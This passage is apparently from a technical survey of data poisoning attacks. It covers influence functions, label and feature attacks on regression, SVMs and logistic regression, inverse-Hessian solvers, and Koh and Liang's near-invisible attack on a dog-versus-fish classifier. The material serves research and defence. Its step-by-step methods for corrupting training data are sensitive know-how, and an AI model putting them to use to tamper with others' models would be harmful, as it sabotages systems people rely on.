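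According to the formula, flipping the only 0 to a 1 should raise θ̂ by 1.33. But when all four labels are 1, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so it has no minimum. A small ridge penalty would restore a minimum, but not at the predicted value.

### The same gradient from influence functions

Koh and Liang started from the weight of a training example and only then turned to its contents. Add a small extra weight ε on an example z to the training objective, so that the learner minimises the mean loss plus εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, the mean gradient plus ε∇_θL(z, θ) is zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

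dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence function, which Koh and Liang derive with a Taylor expansion they describe as not fully rigorous. It also follows from the implicit function theorem, with ε in place of the label.

To change a label from y to y′, let z′ be the same example with the new label, and shift weight from z to z′. The influence of z′ counts positively and that of z negatively. A full replacement shifts a weight of 1/n, which is what each example has in the mean, so

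change in θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇_θ L(z′, θ̂) − ∇_θ L(z, θ̂)]

For a small change in the label, the difference in brackets is ∂_y∇_θL times that change, and the formula becomes the derivative of θ̂ found above. Koh and Liang confirm that their attack is equivalent to Mei and Zhu's for continuous data. They give the formula for changes in inputs and state that "analogous equations also apply for changes in y". Their definition of the final gradient omits the factor 1/n, but this doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

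The replacement formula, which Koh and Liang recommend for discrete changes, including changes to class labels, does not require y′ to be close to y. For the usual losses, it gives the same estimate as the derivative. The parameter gradient of squared error is (f − y)∇f, and that of cross-entropy is −Σₖ yₖ∇log pₖ. Both are linear in the label, so the difference in brackets equals ∂_y∇_θL times the change in the label exactly, whatever its size. The estimated effect of a complete flip is therefore the slope multiplied by the change in the label, and in the four-example classifier the replacement formula also gives −1.33.

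For inputs, the two formulas differ. In the ridge example, moving the third input from 3 to 4 changes the slope by −0.161. The derivative predicts −0.173, while the replacement formula predicts −0.236. The replacement formula is less accurate here because it keeps the Hessian from the old data, even though it uses the new input's true gradient.

### Influence is not label sensitivity

The influence of upweighting an example differs from the influence of its label, though the two are easily confused. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that, for squared error and logistic loss without any penalty, giving an example an extra weight of 1/n has the same first-order effect as moving its label by its residual, the label minus the model's prediction. Removing the example corresponds to moving its label onto the prediction.

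In the ridge example, the model predicts 2.8 for the third label, so the residual is 0.2. The influence estimate of how much removing that example changes the slope is therefore −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. Retraining without it, with the penalty unchanged, lowers the slope by 0.1, to 5/6. The first-order estimate is too small because the example's own label pulls the fit toward it, which shrinks the residual. Moving the label to 2.5, the model's prediction for that input when trained only on the other two examples, has exactly the same effect as removing the example.

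An attacker who ranks labels by upweighting influence will overlook examples that the model fits well. Their residuals are close to zero, and so is their influence, even if changing their labels would change the model a lot. Another problem for classifiers is that upweighting influence gives each training example the same number whichever class the new label names. Geertsema and Geertsema cite earlier work on fairness that used this kind of ranking to choose which labels to flip.

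They tested both quantities against retraining on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 2,000 training images and about 41,000 parameters. In each trial, they moved between 1% and 30% of one label's weight from the true class to a random other class and retrained the network. They scored the predicted changes in the network's outputs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change. The label gradient scored 0.92 and upweighting influence scored −0.20. On three tabular datasets, with networks of 769 to 3,841 parameters, the label gradient scored at least 0.99.

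These conditions are favourable, and large networks trained in the usual way meet few of them. The networks here had a single hidden layer and a ridge penalty, training ran until the gradient was almost exactly zero, and each retraining began from the original parameters, which kept it near the same minimum. Even so, replacing the exact Hessian with a common approximation lowered the score on the digits from 0.92 to 0.74.

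### One linear solve for every label

The formula for dA/dyᵢ multiplies three factors, and the order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. Working from the right, the attacker first computes H⁻¹∂_y∇_θL(zᵢ, θ̂), the movement of the parameters, by solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the model has parameters. Each label needs its own solve, so the 500,000 soft-label weights of CIFAR-10 require 500,000 solves.

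Working from the left, the attacker solves a single system,

H s = ∇A(θ̂)

and then obtains the slope for every label from

dA/dyᵢ = −(1/n) sᵀ ∂_y∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂)

This is the adjoint order. It works because H is symmetric and ∇A is the same for every training label. Koh and Liang compute the vector s, which they call s_test, once per test example and reuse it for the whole training set. They compute it as an inverse-Hessian-vector product, without forming H. In the ridge example, s is 0.267/5 = 0.053, and multiplying it by xᵢ/3 gives the three slopes already found.

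For cross-entropy, the slope dA/dyᵢₖ is 1/n times the rate at which log pₖ(xᵢ) changes as the parameters move along the vector s. An attacker could estimate the slopes for all the classes of an image by running the model on it twice, once with the trained parameters and once after a small step along s, and comparing the log-probabilities. Because a step along s raises A, the attacker moves label weight from the classes whose log-probability rises most to those whose log-probability falls most.

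Geertsema and Geertsema used this order on a million training examples from HIGGS, a physics dataset. After less than five minutes of setup, one graphics processor took less than 0.2 seconds to compute how a given prediction depended on all million labels. Retraining once per label would have taken a million runs.

The right-to-left order is better when the change is already decided and the attacker wants to know its effect on every prediction. Geertsema and Geertsema used a set of California house prices in which all values above $500,000 are recorded as $500,001, and asked how a model's predictions would change if those capped values were 20% higher. A single solve gave the change in θ̂ and, from it, the changes in all 5,160 held-out predictions, which matched retraining with a score of 0.99. An attacker can use the left-to-right order to choose which labels to change, then the right-to-left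 order to check the combined effect of changing them.

A solve is accurate only for the model at which the attacker computed it. After the attacker lowers the third label in the ridge example from 3 to 2, the derivative of A with respect to θ is 1.067, four times its value on the clean data, and the slopes for all three labels have also quadrupled. Yu and colleagues accept this inaccuracy. They linearise the attacker's objective once, at the clean data, and choose the permitted perturbation that minimises the linear version. Mei and Zhu, like Koh and Liang, instead solve again after each retraining, which requires one training run and one solve per step but keeps the slopes up to date.

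## Attacks on linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines

Mei and Zhu tried their attack on three learners. Ordinary least squares is the easiest to attack because its fitted parameters are linear in the labels, so the attacker can derive a formula for the best attack instead of searching for it.

### Hiding a warming trend

The training data consist of 101 examples, giving the number of days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to them slopes down by 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants a slope of zero or more and may change the day counts but not the years.

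Write x̄ for the mean of the inputs and S for the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². The least-squares slope is

β̂ = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/S

so aᵢ is the derivative of the slope with respect to label i. If the attacker adds δᵢ to each label, the slope changes by Σᵢ aᵢδᵢ, and the line becomes flat when this sum equals −β̂. Infinitely many sets of changes achieve that, and the cheapest depends on how the attacker measures effort.

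If effort is the sum of the squared changes, many small changes cost less than one large one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the cheapest changes are proportional to the aᵢ. Scaling them to flatten the line gives

δᵢ = −β̂(xᵢ − x̄)

If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker makes it. The attacker then spends everything on the label that moves the slope most, which belongs to the point j farthest from the mean:

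δⱼ = −β̂S/(xⱼ − x̄), with every other change zero

Take five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with a fitted slope of −0.5. The mean is 0 and S is 10, so the two attacks are:

| Effort measure | Changes to the labels | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Absolute | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

Lowering the label at x = −2 by 2.5 would work just as well as raising the one at x = 2.

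With the squared measure, the attack on the lake data tilts the whole record around 1950, from five fewer days of ice in 1900 to five more in 2000. With the absolute measure, it adds roughly 170 days of ice to the year 2000 and leaves the other hundred years unchanged. Mei and Zhu's plots show the same contrast.

The tilted record is much harder to detect than the one with a single large change, which leaves an obvious outlier. The labels and the fitted line tilt by the same amount, so every residual stays the same, and a defender who looks for badly fitted points finds nothing new. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts inspect the most extreme data points, which would expose the single large change but not the tilt.

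The regression attack in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* also changes only labels, but it is meant to raise the model's error on a validation set. In trials with 100 training points, the error rose on test data that the attacker had not used, too.

### Steering a classifier to chosen weights

In the other two experiments, the attacker may change features but not labels, and wants the learner's weights w to match a target w*. The attacker's objective is

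A = ½‖w − w*‖² + ½c‖X − X₀‖²

where X₀ is the original table of features, X is the altered one, and the last term adds up the squared changes. There is no formula for the best attack here, so Mei and Zhu follow the implicit gradient and retrain after every step.

For the support vector machine, Mei and Zhu used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker wants it to look as though only alcohol content matters. They got the target weights by relabelling the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average and training a second machine on the new labels. They compared their attack with a naive one that moves each wine to the nearest point where the target model would classify it without any loss. Both attacks produced the target weights, but the naive one required an effort of 515 and the optimised one 370. The optimised attack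 mostly changed the alcohol values, so that strong wines seemed to be good ones.

The logistic regression model was a spam filter trained on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, such as how often certain words occur. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", a useful clue. Deleting the word from every email achieved this with an effort of 390, while the optimised attack needed 232. The optimised attack lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped separate the two.

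The Hessian for this attack has a simple form:

H = (1/n)[Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + μI]

Here pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for one of the two classes, and μ is the strength of the learner's ridge penalty, which guarantees that H is invertible. An email that the filter classifies with near certainty has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) close to zero, so it adds almost no curvature. If the classification is also correct, small changes to the email's features barely change the weights.

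The optimised attacks required clearly smaller changes to the training data than the alternatives, though each was tested on only one dataset. Mei and Zhu call the attacker's goals fictitious, and they assume a powerful attacker who can change every training example. A real spammer can choose the words in spam but cannot insert "credit" into other people's legitimate mail.

### The support vector machine's multipliers

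A support vector machine's weights are a weighted sum of its training examples:

w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

The labels are +1 and −1, and each example has a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and a cap C. The multiplier is 0 for points safely on the correct side of the margin, C for points that violate it, and usually in between for points exactly on its edge. Mei and Zhu differentiate the sum with the multipliers held fixed, so moving xᵢ changes w at a rate of αᵢyᵢ. But training also determines the multipliers, so they change with the data.

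Holding the multipliers fixed can give a derivative with the wrong sign, as an example with two points shows. Let x₁ = 1 have the label +1 and x₂ = −1 the label −1, with C = 1. Both points lie on the margin's edge, so w = 2/(x₁ − x₂) = 1, and both multipliers are 0.5. According to the fixed-multiplier formula, moving x₁ to the right raises w at a rate of 0.5. In fact, w falls at a rate of 0.5, because the margin widens as the points move apart.

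Biggio and colleagues had already handled this correctly in 2012. They require every point on the margin's edge to stay on it as the poisoned point moves, and solve the resulting linear equations for the rates at which the multipliers and the intercept change. In the two-point case, both multipliers fall at a rate of 0.5, which brings the derivative of w to −0.5. The calculation is valid only while no point joins or leaves the margin's edge, so they take small steps of fixed length. The attack can also stall if the poisoned point's multiplier drops to zero, because the point then has no influence on the model and its gradient vanishes.

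Mei and Zhu's wine attack still reached its target. They retrained the support vector machine after each step, so they measured the risk of a trained model, however poor the gradient was. But because of the gradient error, 370 may not be the lowest possible effort. Mei and Zhu describe this attack as a convex problem, in which a local search would find the lowest-effort attack. The problem is convex if the multipliers are fixed, because w is then linear in the features, but it may not be convex if the multipliers change with the features. In the two-point case with a target weight of 2 and c = 0.1, the second derivative of A with respect to x₁ is −0.15 at the original data, so A is not convex there.

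### Adding points to a regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* attacks linear regression by adding points instead of altering existing ones. The attacker chooses the features and label of each added point, keeping them between 0 and 1, the range to which the learner has scaled the real data. The poisoned points make up as much as 20% of the training set. The baseline, an attack adapted from classification, copies real points, changes each label from y to 1 − y, and then optimises only the features.

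The largest gain over this baseline came on house prices, with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. At 20% poisoning, the baseline raised the mean squared error to 0.054 and the best attack raised it to 0.369, or 6.83 times as much. The figures in *Manipulating Machine Learning* suggest that this gain came mostly from the starting labels and the attacker's objective, although the paper attributes much of it to optimising the labels along with the features. Adding label optimisation to the baseline, with no other change, gave an error of 0.052. Starting from labels rounded to 0 or 1 gave 0.172, whether or not the attack then optimised them. The error rose to 0.369 when the attacker maximised the loss on separate validation data instead of the training data.

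Optimising the labels adds so little because the label gradient always pushes a poisoned label further from the clean model's prediction, until the label reaches the edge of the permitted range. An attacker can simply start with the label there. *Manipulating Machine Learning* uses this in a shortcut that needs no gradients. It draws points from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, rounds their features to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme label does more harm. On the house-price data, this took about a tenth of a second, against more than five minutes for the optimised attack. The optimised attack usually did more damage, but the shortcut beat it by 11% on a loan dataset.

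Either kind of attack can cause large errors. One of the datasets concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors must set carefully. An optimised attack on the lasso changed the median patient's predicted dose by 75% with 8% poisoned data, and by 139% with 20%.

### When the learner chooses its regularisation

A ridge penalty of strength λ changes the least-squares slope to

β̂ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ/(S + nλ)

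if the intercept goes unpenalised. In the five-point example, a penalty with nλ = 10 halves the effect of every label. An attacker who wants a steep slope must then make larger changes. But the slope is zero only when the numerator is zero, and λ doesn't appear in the numerator. Ridge regularisation therefore gives no protection at all against the lake attack, which needs exactly the same changes at any λ.

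Most attacks that aim to raise a model's error push its weights away from zero or reverse their direction. Regularisation can help against these attacks, especially if the learner retunes the regularisation strength λ after the attack. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses the λ that minimises the loss on a validation set, while the attacker chooses poisoned points that maximise the same loss.

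They trained logistic regressions on three pairs of image classes, including the digits 0 and 8, with 512 training images and up to 85 poisoned ones. When λ stayed at the value that suited the clean data, test error rose steeply as they added poison. When the learner could choose λ again, the error rose moderately and then levelled off. Fixing λ at a very high value also kept the error stable, but that model underfitted and did clearly worse without an attack.

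The protection from tuning λ depends, though, on validation data that the attacker cannot alter. The learner in these experiments had 171 such images, which the attacker could see but not change. If a learner tunes λ on data from the same untrusted source as its training set, the poison could distort its choice of λ.

### Searching for the worst attack

A defender would like to know the most damage any attack can do, and researchers have worked this out for one very simple learner, the straight line that some databases fit to their sorted keys to predict where each record is stored. An attacker can slow down searches by inserting keys that spoil the fit. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that the best single key to insert always lies right next to an existing one, so the attacker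 only has to check a short list of candidates.

Repeatedly adding the single most damaging key does not always produce the most damaging set of keys. With the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, this greedy method adds 12 and then 10, but adding 37 and 38 does more damage. Still, in 3,000 cases where Sato and colleagues could compute the best attack, the greedy method always achieved at least 93.3% of the best attack's effect.

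Logistic regression with several features is much harder. Costa and colleagues study an attacker who adds points with fixed labels and a learner that minimises the total loss plus λ‖w‖². In their reformulation, t is the score the model gives an example, signed so that a positive score favours the wrong class. The loss is φ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), and its derivative σ(t) is the probability of the wrong class. The zero-gradient condition contains σ(t) for every example, and the problem is non-convex because an equation of the form α = σ(t) describes a curve.

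To avoid these curves, Costa and colleagues use a second function, φ*(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α). For every t, and every α from 0 to 1,

φ(t) + φ*(α) − αt ≥ 0

with equality only when α = σ(t). They treat α as a free variable for each example and require the sum of these expressions to be at most zero. As none of them can be negative, all must be zero, so every α takes the right value. The products αt would still be a problem, but the zero-gradient condition fixes their total at −2λ‖w‖². The requirement becomes

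Σᵢ [φ(tᵢ) + φ*(αᵢ)] + 2λ‖w‖² ≤ 0

which is convex. Some products of variables remain elsewhere in the problem, all of them involving the poisoned points.

A solver can use this form to compute an upper bound on the damage. For a breast-cancer dataset with 10% added poison, the best attack that Costa and colleagues found raised the loss on the clean data to 57.7. The solver's upper bound was 98.9, compared with 156 from a cruder calculation. Across eight datasets and four poisoning budgets, the new bounds were between 4% and 78% above the best known attack. None of their 128 hour-long runs closed the gap between attack and bound, so the attacks may be nearly optimal or much stronger ones may exist. Categorical features make an exact answer even harder to find. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation*, *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*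 (2025) proved optimality only on toy examples and then turned to a heuristic.

Costa and colleagues also measured what attacks from an ordinary local search do to accuracy on unseen data. The table gives the average loss for five of the datasets, in percentage points:

| Dataset | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 28.7 |
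| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The stock market model was right only 51% of the time before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. On Spambase, quadrupling the poison raised the loss that the attacker was maximising from about 908 to 998 but hardly affected accuracy, which can happen when extra poison makes a model more confident in mistakes it already makes.

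### Whether simple heuristics are enough

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that bilevel optimisation uses more computation than is needed to poison linear classifiers. They criticise the 2012 attack on support vector machines, which Biggio had helped to devise. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, places poisoned points where examples of one class are densest and gives them the other class's label. The classes then overlap, and no straight boundary can separate them. Each poisoned image is a weighted mixture of real images, so the attacker optimises 15 to 30 mixing weights instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The method never retrains the model and doesn't need the learner's training set, only similar data.

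They tested it on support vector machines and logistic regression, using pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. With up to 20% of the training data poisoned, it reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the learner's regularisation was weak. It took about 11 seconds on the digits, while the gradient attacks took two to eight minutes. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it took under ten seconds, while the gradient attacks took up to five hours.

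Costa and colleagues' local search solves the bilevel problem from five random starting points in under a second on seven of their eight datasets, all with at most 33 features. On the eighth, Spambase, which has 57 features, it took between 8 and 68 seconds. A good solver makes bilevel attacks fast on small tables of data, but they may well remain slow on high-dimensional inputs such as CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each.

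The heuristic does as much damage as the gradient attacks in the comparison, but it may still do less than the best bilevel attack, because those gradient attacks are local searches. Cinà and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example that their heuristic puts the poison far from the point where it would do the most harm. The data may also limit every attack, so that good and bad ones do similar damage. Suya, Zhang and colleagues prove in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) that, for normally distributed data, linear classifiers can withstand even the best attack if the classes are compact and far apart and the attacker has few places to put poison.

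The heuristic's points are also easy to recognise. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes that they cluster tightly around the mean of the class they imitate, and bases its defences on this. A bilevel attack can include stealth as a constraint, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* does. Without one, optimised points tend to lie at the edges of the permitted range, where they may be just as conspicuous.

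Cinà and colleagues are persuasive about the case they tested, in which an attacker with a large budget wants a linear classifier to fail in general. Their heuristic cannot target particular weights or keep the changes small. The lake, wine and spam attacks required both, and Mei and Zhu's optimised attacks needed 28% less effort than the simple alternatives on the wine data and 41% less on the spam data.

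## Koh and Liang's attack on a neural network's features

A computer can invert the Hessian of Mei and Zhu's 57-feature spam filter almost instantly, but inverting the Hessian of a model with thousands or millions of parameters is slow or impossible. Koh and Liang showed how to compute the same gradient without forming the Hessian, and they used that gradient to change what a neural network's classifier learned from photographs.

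### Multiplying by a matrix without forming it

Building the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations for n examples and p parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. One of Koh and Liang's test models, a logistic regression on MNIST handwritten digits, had 55,000 examples and 7,840 parameters. Building and inverting its Hessian would take about four trillion operations.

In the adjoint order, the attacker needs only s, the solution of Hs = v with v = ∇A, and several methods can find it using nothing but products of H with a vector. Such a product measures how the training gradient g changes when the parameters move a short distance along the vector u:

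Hu ≈ [g(θ + εu) − g(θ)]/ε, for a small ε

In the two-example fit, the gradient g is 2.5θ − 3. Moving θ from 1.2 to 1.3 changes g by 0.25, which is the Hessian, 2.5, times the step, 0.1. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients during training, can find the product of the Hessian and a vector u exactly by differentiating g·u with u held fixed. Pearlmutter described a fast way to compute these products in 1994. In an ICLR Blogposts benchmark, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library for three common network designs. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for two of them.

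### Conjugate gradients

To solve Hs = v, the attacker can minimise the function

q(t) = ½tᵀHt − vᵀt

Its gradient is Ht − v, which is zero exactly when t = s. The conjugate gradient method moves to the lowest point along one direction, then picks a new direction that doesn't undo the progress already made.

Suppose H has curvature 0.8 along one axis, 0.2 along the other and zeros off the diagonal, and v = (1, 1). The answer is s = (1/0.8, 1/0.2) = (1.25, 5). Starting from zero, conjugate gradients first moves along v to the lowest point in that direction, t = (2, 2). The remaining error, v − Ht, is (−0.6, 0.6). Ordinary gradient descent would move in that direction next. Conjugate gradients adds 0.36 times the previous direction to it, which gives (−0.24, 0.96), and the lowest point along this line is the exact answer, (1.25, 5).

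With p parameters, the method needs at most p steps in exact arithmetic, and far fewer often give a good approximation. Each step still passes through all n training examples, which takes O(np) time.

### The sampled series

Koh and Liang found a different method much faster. They took it from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who had developed it to speed up training. It starts from a series for the inverse of a number h between 0 and 1:

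1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

The same series, known as the Neumann series, works for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range. The attacker can add up its terms with a simple recursion that starts at s₀ = v:

sⱼ = v + (I − H)sⱼ₋₁

Here I is the identity matrix. Applied to the example above, the recursion gives:

| Step | Steep direction (curvature 0.8) | Flat direction (curvature 0.2) |
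|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 4.57 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 4.95 |
| Exact answer | 1.25 | 5.00 |

The series converges slowly in directions of low curvature. Agarwal and colleagues' analysis requires at least 2κ ln(4κ) terms, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a ratio of 1,000, that is about 17,000 terms.

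If a curvature is 2 or more, the series does not converge. The earlier ridge regression had a Hessian of 5 and v = 0.267, so the attacker has to scale the Hessian down by a step size α and multiply the result by α at the end. With α = 0.1, the running totals are 0.027, 0.040, 0.047 and 0.050, which approach the correct value of 0.053. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the recursion amounts to gradient descent on a quadratic function, which here is q.

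Every step so far uses the full Hessian. Koh and Liang instead use the Hessian of one training example, drawn at random at each step, which reduces the computation per step from O(np) to O(p). The estimate remains correct on average because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues had applied the method only to models such as logistic regression, where one example's Hessian has a simple form. With Pearlmutter's products, the method works for any model that software can differentiate twice.

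Sampling makes the estimate noisy. In the ridge regression, the three examples have curvatures of 1.33, 4.33 and 9.33, which average 5. With α = 0.1, a long run of the sampled recursion has a standard deviation of 0.022 around the correct value of 0.053. Averaging ten independent runs reduces this to 0.007. Koh and Liang also average r runs of t steps each. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this repetition is the main difference between their solver and the plain series.

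Sampling also requires smaller steps. In the ridge example with α = 0.3, the full-Hessian recursion still converges, but if the attacker samples one example at a time, the expected squared error eventually grows by 23% per step because the third example's curvature is so large. Sampling several examples per step reduces the problem. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the method may fail to converge if these batches are too small, and explains how to choose the settings from the sum of the Hessian's curvatures and the largest curvature. Even with good settings, accurate results often take thousands of steps, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes.

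The solve takes O(rtp) operations, and multiplying s by a vector for each training example takes O(np), for a total of O(np + rtp). Koh and Liang used ten runs of 5,000 steps on the digits model, which comes to about 800 million operations instead of four trillion. Those runs made 50,000 random draws from 55,000 training examples, so the solve did not use all of them.

### Damping and smoothed losses

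Neural networks can have directions of negative curvature, especially if training stops early. In such a direction, the terms of the series grow instead of shrinking, and q has no minimum for conjugate gradients to find. Koh and Liang therefore use damping, which adds a small constant λ to every curvature. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of −0.005 becomes 0.005, and the solver can proceed.

Damping biases the estimate. With λ = 0.01, it barely affects a curvature of 1, but it doubles a curvature of 0.01 and so halves the estimated movement of the parameters in that direction. The parameters move most in flat directions, so damping can remove much of the effect the attacker wants to measure. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) add in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that λ is hard to choose, because users may have no correct answer to compare with, and that the estimate can diverge if λ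 is too small.

Early stopping also leaves the training gradient nonzero, although the derivation assumes it is zero. Koh and Liang argue that the estimate is still meaningful near a minimum. If the learner took one more step, to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, the parameters would move partly because the data changed and partly because training was unfinished. To first order, the movement due to unfinished training is the same whichever example the attacker reweights, so it does not affect comparisons between examples.

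The support vector machine poses a different problem. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), depends on the margin m by which the model gets an example right, and is made of two straight pieces. The second derivative is zero on both, so the Hessian contains no curvature except the ridge penalty's, and its inverse is far too large. Koh and Liang replace the hinge, for this calculation only, with

τ log(1 + e^((1 − m)/τ))

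which rounds off the corner and approaches the hinge as τ shrinks. At the corner its curvature is 1/(4τ), or 250 for τ = 0.001. On a machine that told ones from sevens, the original hinge greatly overestimated the effect of removing training images. With τ = 0.001, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.95, and even with τ = 0.1 it was 0.91.

### Checks against retraining

To test the estimates, Koh and Liang picked a digit that the logistic regression misclassified, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained the model after each removal. The predicted changes in the loss on that digit closely matched the actual changes, whether the predictions used conjugate gradients or the sampled series. A single run of the series was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

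The Hessian was essential to this accuracy. Many training images of sevens make a classifier of ones and sevens worse at recognising other sevens, but without the Hessian, the formula implies that they all help, because pixel values are never negative.

Koh and Liang ran a harder test on a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. They used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the digits because they had to retrain the network many times. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

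That is a good result for a model that breaks the theory's assumptions, but the test was easy. Each retraining started from the parameters already learned and ran for 30,000 steps, which favours a method that predicts small movements from those parameters. The network was also tiny, and later studies of deeper networks found the estimates much less reliable. All of these checks involved removing whole examples, so none tested the derivative with respect to a pixel, which the attack requires.

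### Changing photographs by less than a grey level

For the attack, Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They built it from Inception v3, an image network already trained on other photographs, and froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, its features, and training adjusts only the last layer's weights on these features. The retrained model was therefore logistic regression on fixed features.

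The attacker chooses a test image that the model classifies correctly and tries to raise the model's loss on it by altering a training image x, without touching its label. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute G, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the pixels of x.
2. Replace x with Π(x + α sign(G)).
3. Retrain the last layer.

The sign function moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount α, however steep its slope. The projection Π then replaces the image with the nearest one that still rounds to the original 8-bit picture, whose colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Koh and Liang ran 100 rounds with α = 0.02.

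Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately, with a fresh copy of the training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of these test images, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

They also attacked 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once by raising the average loss over them. Altering one training image, which showed both a dog and a fish and was labelled "fish", made the model classify the dog as a fish in 16 of the 30. A copy of the experiment's code and output on notebook.community confirms that no pixel value changed by more than half a grey level.

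A person cannot tell the altered image from the original, but the restriction also makes the attack harder to carry out. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value and undo the attack. The attack works only if the learner receives the fractional pixel values, which someone who posts pictures on the web cannot ensure.

Anyone who listed the retrained model's training errors would also have found the altered image at once. In the output on notebook.community, the model misclassifies only one of the 1,800 training images, the poisoned one.

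### Why such small changes were enough

The frozen layers greatly amplify small changes. In pixel space, the attack moved the training image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In feature space, it moved the dog-and-fish picture by 11.1, while fish images lay an average of 12.9 from the centre of their class.

Koh and Liang also found that the attack moves the image in directions in which the other training images vary little. The model had 2,048 weights but only 1,800 training images, so in at least 248 directions the training data don't constrain the weights. The only curvature in those directions comes from the ridge penalty, which was 0.001 in the experiment with Koh's dog, so the inverse Hessian multiplies any change in the gradient there by 1,000. An attacker who moves one image's features in those directions can therefore change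 the model without the other training data counteracting the change.

The choice of training image matters as well. In those free directions, the weights shift by approximately

(1/n) × 1,000 × (1 − p) × the change in features

where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's own label. For the dog-and-fish picture, p was 0.77, the lowest of any training image, so the weights shift by about 0.13 times the change in features. For an image with p = 0.999, the factor is 0.0006. Ambiguous or mislabelled images therefore make the best targets.

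Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples, which would leave fewer free directions. Their experiment also favoured the attack because the implicit gradient is valid for ridge-penalised logistic regression. The 2,048 by 2,048 Hessian is small enough to invert directly, in about 16 billion operations. The attack therefore did not depend on the fast solver and provides little evidence about how well the solver would guide an attack on a whole network.

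Later work suggests that the frozen layers mattered more than the influence gradient. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same network on the same task without using a Hessian at all. They took a photograph b from one class and searched for a similar-looking image x whose features f(x) matched those of the target t in the other class:

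minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

They then added x to the training set with b's label, which still looked correct. To fit x, the last layer had to move its boundary, which usually put the target on the wrong side too. One added image succeeded for all 1,099 targets, while average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The comparison with 57% is not quite fair, because Koh and Liang altered an existing training image and kept the changes within half a grey level, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and allowed larger changes. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports a similar result with another frozen network, where one poisoned dog image flipped all ten targets tested.

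When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a different network train, the decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed and moved the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

### From pixels to ratings

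Koh and Liang's attack changed only training inputs, and they state that they did not test attacks that make discrete changes. Separately, they randomly flipped labels in a collection of emails to see whether influence functions could help a person find the errors.

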